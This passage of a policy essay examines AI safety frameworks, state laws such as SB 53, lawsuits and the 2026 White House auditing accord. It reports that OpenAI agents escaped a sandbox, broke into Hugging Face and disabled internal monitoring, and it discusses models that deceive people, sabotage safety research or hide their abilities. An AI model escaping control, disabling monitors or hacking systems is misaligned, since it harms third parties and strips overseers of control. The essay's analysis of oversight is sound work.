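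Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that if even Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", as he believes, getting others to copy it does too little good to justify speeding up the field.

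In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

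OpenAI's clause keeps the strict default, and the public would know when OpenAI used the clause. Anthropic has no exception to announce, since its strictest safeguards are no longer commitments. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the clause's conditions, and clauses of this kind can spread the lowest standard, because a single reckless release gives every company with such a clause grounds to relax. Google DeepMind also left itself discretion, warning in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

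Williams and Freund feared that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's would weaken them without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, found that four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause. The best overall grade was a C+. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the grades are expert judgements, so a different panel might have been more generous. Readers can check the finding about pause pledges more easily, by comparing successive versions of a published policy, but the finding doesn't show that any company was following Anthropic's lead.

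### When Anthropic said it had reached the threshold

Version 3.4 had its first serious test within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic said that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a private version of the report and other confidential data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report, just below the threshold of 2. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration, although most of the researchers involved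 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. No current measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold required judgement.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in an amended prospectus for its stock market flotation, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

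Under the old policy, meeting a threshold of this kind would have raised the question of whether Anthropic had to stop. The new policy instead required Anthropic to carry out its own plans for security, monitoring and reporting. It was unclear whether Anthropic also owed the public an outside review, because that duty applies to reports on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Although the company had met the threshold, it had said the day before the filing that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, an assessment it called uncertain.

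Still, Anthropic declared the threshold met although it could have waited for firmer data. That fits the argument that companies are more candid when declaring a threshold met doesn't require them to stop.

### Cases where a framework changed what a company did

The clearest case of a framework binding a laboratory is Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. To comply with it, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It put the safeguards into effect for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that the models had crossed the threshold that requires them. The company says that having a requirement to meet spurred the work, and it has since promised to keep protections at least as strong. This is Anthropic's own account, and it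 might have built something similar anyway. But the safeguards do restrict what customers can do with its models.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safety standard was difficult but achievable, and the company met it at what it calls reasonable cost. It dropped commitments that it expected to be much more expensive. Voluntary food logos likewise give a company little reason to improve a product that is far from qualifying for one.

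The roadmap has also had some results. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027, with only moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but outsiders can ask more specific questions about a goal with a deadline.

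Amodei announced the biggest delay so far at the end of November. Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay to training and that he would extend it if necessary.

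These are real sacrifices, but Amodei presented them as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants, not as requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. They show that Anthropic is currently willing to slow down, but not that its framework would make it do so under a different chief executive or in a worse financial year.

The delay also complicates the case for dropping the pause commitment. Six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause in the old policy, but a company that can delay that long could also promise to do so in advance. Amodei still considers pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

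### Honest revision or a moving pass mark?

Anthropic's changes could be an honest response to experience, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test for dangers that did not yet exist. Or the company may have loosened its requirements once meeting them became expensive.

The timing of one change is the strongest evidence for the less flattering reading. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed both the threshold and the duty to explain. Anthropic said it was restructuring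 the policy before it reached the higher danger levels, which is hard to reconcile with how close it had already come to this threshold.

However, on the same day it described the difficulty, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It was therefore already doing much of the analysis that the old threshold would have required, but it avoided having to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

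A company's stated reasons for changing its safety framework are weak evidence about whether it did so for convenience. Anthropic has given more reasons than might be expected of a company with something to hide, and it has kept old versions online so that anyone can compare them. But a company that had changed its framework for convenience would also give reasons, including some good ones.

Advance notice would be more informative. A company that publishes a proposed change several months ahead, while its models are still well short of the threshold, can't be reacting to a result it has just seen. Advance notice also gives critics time to respond. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

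Approval by someone with no stake in the next release would be better still. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy itself. If the trust could veto any change that weakened a commitment, Anthropic would lose little as long as its reasons persuaded the trustees.

A company could also apply the old threshold alongside the new one for a year and publish both results. If Anthropic had done this, the public would know whether any of its models released since February had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, and therefore whether dropping that threshold had made any difference.

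## Who can penalise a broken AI promise?

A company can usually rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. Breaking a promise that is still in place carries more legal risk, because the company may have deceived the public, which consumer protection law forbids. Since January 2026, California law has also required the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

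### Deceiving the public

The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The same test applies to statements the company made voluntarily.

In 2012 the FTC applied this law to Google. The company had told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of its tracking, because Safari's default settings blocked most outside cookies and so had the same effect. But Safari accepted cookies from any company to which the user had submitted a form. Google's code sent an invisible form from the user's browser, which let Google place its cookies. Jonathan Mayer, one of the Stanford researchers who had measured the AdChoices icon, exposed the practice that February.

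The FTC also accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code, which required members to disclose how they collected and used data. So a company that claims to follow a voluntary code can face a government case if it doesn't. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. The penalty was a record for violating an FTC order, but it equalled only about four hours of Google's revenue that year.

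The FTC could seek a fine only because Google was already under an order from a 2011 case about its social network, Buzz. The order barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices or its compliance with industry codes. For a first deception, the agency can usually obtain only an order to stop. It can then fine the company for breaking that order.

AI safety promises are harder to fit into this law. Google's statement described what happened in a browser, which outsiders could check. A safety framework mostly describes what a company will do later, and a company that sincerely changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. It may also be hard to show that a promise to test models for weapons risks affects consumers' choices. Someone who wants a chatbot to draft letters may never have heard of the promise, though a hospital buying the same model might care.

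Vague claims are even harder to prove false. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The complaint cites the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. It also cites LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". A court could check whether those protections were always on, but it would struggle to decide whether safety was core to the company's mission.

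The FTC is now looking into AI companies too. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These are demands for information, not charges.

### Making a company follow its own plan

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies whether or not consumers were misled. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

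All these developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering its intended uses among other things. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) lists the topics a framework must address, including how the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and makes sure staff follow the plan. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful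 human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. So an AI agent escaping and breaking into another company's servers might not count. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries of these incidents that don't name the companies.

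The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Suppose a company would earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model two weeks early, before finishing the safeguards its framework requires. Even if the attorney general were certain to notice, the company would still gain $49 million after paying the maximum penalty if a court counted the release as one violation. Bad publicity could reduce that gain, as could a court that counted each missing safeguard as a separate violation.

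SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, and they are often the only people who know whether the company followed its plan. But the company still writes the plan, so it can comply by following a weak one, and would not comply if it fell slightly short of a demanding one.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The AI Act is the binding law in the EU, and companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The three arrangements compare as follows.

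| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Framework | Company writes it on listed topics | Company writes it on listed topics | Company writes it, but the code names risks it must assess |
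| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the revised version dropped that ban.

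The EU's code specifies more of what a company's safety framework must contain. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They choose their own risk levels, but the levels must be measurable, and the companies must say what they will do at each. They must also send the framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

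### One condition or two?

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow.

At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

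OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it required them only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company had explained the autonomy condition in the safety report it published with the model. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

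Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

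OpenAI's reading may be what the framework intended, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. But OpenAI published the clarification only when it released the model, and it alone judged whether the model met the second condition. Someone who read the framework a week earlier could reasonably have expected the safeguards to be in place.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the second condition to its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Companies may adopt whatever plan they like and change it as needed, as long as they follow it and tell the truth about it. Amending the framework earlier would have given the public an accurate description of OpenAI's rules, but it would not have made the model safer.

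The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Until a court or the attorney general interprets a framework, companies will not know how much an ambiguous sentence protects them.

### California's case against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI nine months later over a different event. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

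A coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation. He already had some leverage over the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring the year before and signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A state can enforce such an agreement more easily than a statement on a website, but it can get one only if it has something the company wants.

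California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says the company replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On 16 November he filed the lawsuit in San Francisco.

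The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53, but that law could still matter because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute as proof of an unlawful business practice. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 does not. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

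Penalties for deception can also be much larger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeal court approved $302 million in penalties on that basis, under this law and the state's false advertising law, against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Bonta's deception claim concerns how OpenAI described its precautions. The company had said that its safeguards included robust monitoring of its models and sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out. Bonta alleges that it also assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and missed or ignored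 signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

The nuisance claim is about the danger itself. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared the company's duty to that of a car or toy maker.

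OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which Bonta disputes.

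No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI might have a stronger defence against the nuisance claim if other laboratories have the same problem, since a court could compare its precautions with theirs. That comparison has little bearing on whether OpenAI described its monitoring accurately. Specific statements make that accuracy easier for Bonta to check, because he can compare a claim about sandboxes with what the agents did.

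### Would penalties make companies promise less?

A company can avoid breaking a promise by not making one, as some ad networks did when they let people opt out but never promised to stop tracking them. If the law punishes only broken promises, lawyers will tell AI companies to write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

Anthropic changed its framework in roughly this way less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, turning some of its commitments into recommendations to the industry. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and it had started to loosen its policy in 2024, before SB 53 existed.

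Lawsuits could also make companies less candid. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the 80 incidents. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

In a separate suit filed on 12 November, four nonprofits asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but they allege unsafe development instead of broken promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings by the companies' executives that AI could cause a catastrophe. The suit will be hard to win, because private plaintiffs under this law must show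 that they lost money or property. Even so, a cautious lawyer might conclude from the suit that executives should talk less about risk.

Fewer promises might still leave the public better informed. Suppose a specific safety promise is worth $10 million to a company in customers' trust, and breaking it would cost $200 million in penalties and lawsuits. A careful company with a 1% chance of breaking the promise expects to lose $2 million, so it makes the promise. A careless company with a 10% chance expects to lose $20 million, so it doesn't. Readers can then tell which company is careful, much as buyers can from a warranty in Grossman's account. If breaking the promise cost only $1 million, both companies would make it, and readers couldn't use it to tell them apart. But the larger penalty helps only readers who notice which companies have made no specific promise, and many people are not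 suspicious enough of silence.

The effect also depends on whether the law penalises omissions. American securities law can make a company liable for leaving important facts out of a share prospectus, as well as for misstating them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, it also warned there that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This is only one company's prospectus, and the law on prospectuses protects investors rather than the public, but the example suggests that liability for omissions can make companies disclose more.

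### Setting a minimum

Legislators could apply the same idea to safety frameworks by setting their minimum content. SB 53 does this only weakly. For example, a company has to discuss outside evaluators but could say that it uses them "where appropriate". Companies that control the wording can satisfy a disclosure duty without telling people much, as they did with cookie banners.

A stronger law would require a company to state, for each named danger, the capability level that triggers action, the evidence it will use, the safeguards it will have in place before release and who decides. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to say in advance whether its extra safeguards depended on one condition or two. Courts could also interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts, so companies would gain nothing from ambiguity.

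The main difficulty is that detailed rules go out of date. Even Anthropic's board could not keep up with changes in its tests, and a legislature would be slower. The EU's approach is more flexible because officials can revise the code without rewriting the AI Act. California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year and can recommend changes, but this review covers which companies and models the law applies to, not what a framework must contain.

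Minimum content rules would still let a company set a lax threshold, as Smart Choices did for breakfast cereals. Preventing that would require a public body to set the threshold, or a legal duty of care that applies whatever the company has promised. Bonta's nuisance claim relies on that kind of duty. If it succeeds, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had said less about its sandboxes. But courts usually apply such duties after something has gone wrong, and companies would still have to work out from the judgment how strong their next sandbox needs to be.

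## Who pays and appoints the auditor? The 2026 White House accord

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, while an auditor with access to a company's systems could find weak safeguards earlier. In September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that each would work with such an auditor, but they did not promise to publish what the auditor finds.

### What the companies signed

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September, the day of a White House lunch on AI. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The White House's December statements list SpaceX instead of xAI, but no company had left or joined. SpaceX had announced in February that it was buying xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his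 xAI*), and Elon Musk signed for the business.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 White House commitments and sent senior figures to the lunch. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. So the head of one of the companies facing an audit wrote most of the terms, in about a week.

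The accord contains four promises, which the companies call "layers of controls and audits". It originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
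| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
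| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure the company fixes any problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards. A board committee that meets on the last permitted day may be reviewing standards settled the day before, probably without a finished audit.

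Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. In October the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

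Supporters of the accord disagree about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. The accord mainly adds dates, which let anyone check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not whether the auditor is any good.

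### What happens when factories hire their own auditors

An auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report creates a 50% chance of losing the contract, its expected cost to the auditor is $10 million. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would do $40 million of damage to the auditor's business, its expected cost is $2 million. The false report is $8 million cheaper, even after counting the risk to the auditor's reputation.

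The best evidence that real auditors respond to such incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. But the factory chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and could hire somebody else the next year.

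Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one under the old system for the two years of the trial. In the other group, they assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements. They sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' readings at some randomly chosen factories. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

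Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the engineers' re-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters.

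Factories under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the other two. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down. An AI company's board committee can shut down the company's own models, but the accord gives no outsider that power. AI audits would also be harder to re-check, because two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model is trying to evade its monitors, whereas an engineer can repeat a dust reading in an afternoon.

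Defenders of the accord could fairly point out that listed companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. But American law provides safeguards for that relationship, many of which were introduced after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company and another $27 million from consulting and other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The White House accord includes a similar committee but does not clearly give it the power to choose the auditor, and it has nothing like the other two safeguards.

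### A privacy seal with worse websites behind it

A certifier that depends on fees also has a reason to accept untrustworthy customers. In the 2000s, websites paid a company called TRUSTe for a seal approving their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, checked sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spyware and junk email. He found that 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

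As with Responsible Care, an easy test probably attracted the wrong applicants. A rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau was harder to get and did not have this problem in Edelman's data. SiteAdvisor mostly measured things other than the privacy practices TRUSTe certified, but few visitors would have known the difference.

TRUSTe also told the public that it re-certified every site annually. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. Visitors couldn't have discovered this from the seal, which looked the same whether or not the site had been re-certified. Similarly, if an AI company says only that it has an external auditor, the public might not be able to tell what the auditor has checked.

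### What a serious AI audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for auditing an AI company. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes such audits. The paper defines an audit as an outsider's rigorous check of whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards.

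An auditor first needs access, because the important evidence is private. An auditor who can only query the released model learns little more than a customer does. To check a company's monitoring, the auditor would need its logs, its internal test results, the models it uses only in-house, and conversations with staff. With that access, the auditor could have an agent attempt a harmless escape from the sandbox and see how long the company takes to notice. Such an exercise before the Hugging Face attack might have shown that OpenAI could lose control of its agents for days without knowing it.

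Staff must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company objected to how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, though he considered that communication his job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

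Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation as well as individual models, and to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as people's dependence on chatbots. The accord's auditors have the narrower task of assessing whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A weak control can pass if the company intended it to do little. Responsible Care's certificates, which set no limit on emissions, had the same flaw.

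The paper also defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Publishing an audit's level would stop a company from passing off a brief review as a thorough one.

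Finding independent auditors will be difficult in a field where most of the experts know one another. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use free access to the companies' models and take money from funders worried about catastrophic risks. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible evaluator, and sceptics object that the two have too many financial and personal ties. These ties don't prove that METR would be lenient, and its review of Anthropic's Risk Report found the public version too reassuring on one point. But a rival company could reasonably want an auditor with fewer connections to Anthropic.

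Gujarat's random assignment of auditors may be hard to copy because only a handful of organisations can currently examine a frontier model. A company would also have to show its most valuable secrets to a firm it did not choose. A workable version might let each company reject one or two auditors for a stated conflict of interest, then assign one of the rest at random. Central payment is easier, since six companies could pay into a common fund now. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could re-check the results by repeating a random sample of the auditor's tests.

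The last requirement is publication. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of what auditors see has to stay confidential, which is one reason they think audits are needed in addition to public reports. But readers could still learn who did the audit, who paid, what the auditor could and couldn't see, what it concluded and which problems remain, since none of this would help someone steal a model.

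Even a published audit may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants common ways of measuring risk, channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty for companies to fix the problems that checks reveal. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise".

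### A regulator that belongs to the industry

A shared body could take the choice of auditor away from individual companies. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

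FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them with its own examiners, and can fine brokers or ban them from the business. Its members pay for it, but a broker can't choose the examiner or dismiss one who finds problems. A similar body for AI could hire specialists on salaries that a government agency might struggle to match, and revise its tests faster than Congress could revise a law. It would also spare companies from commissioning six audits to six different standards.

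But FINRA is much less voluntary than "self-regulator" suggests. American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without similar legal backing, an AI standards body would look more like Responsible Care, in which a company that disliked the rules could leave and keep selling.

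Its small membership could be a problem too. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one and keep operating. If five AI companies paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget, so a threat to quit would be serious. The nuclear industry's INPO also depended on a small group of powerful members, but none could escape the federal regulator by leaving.

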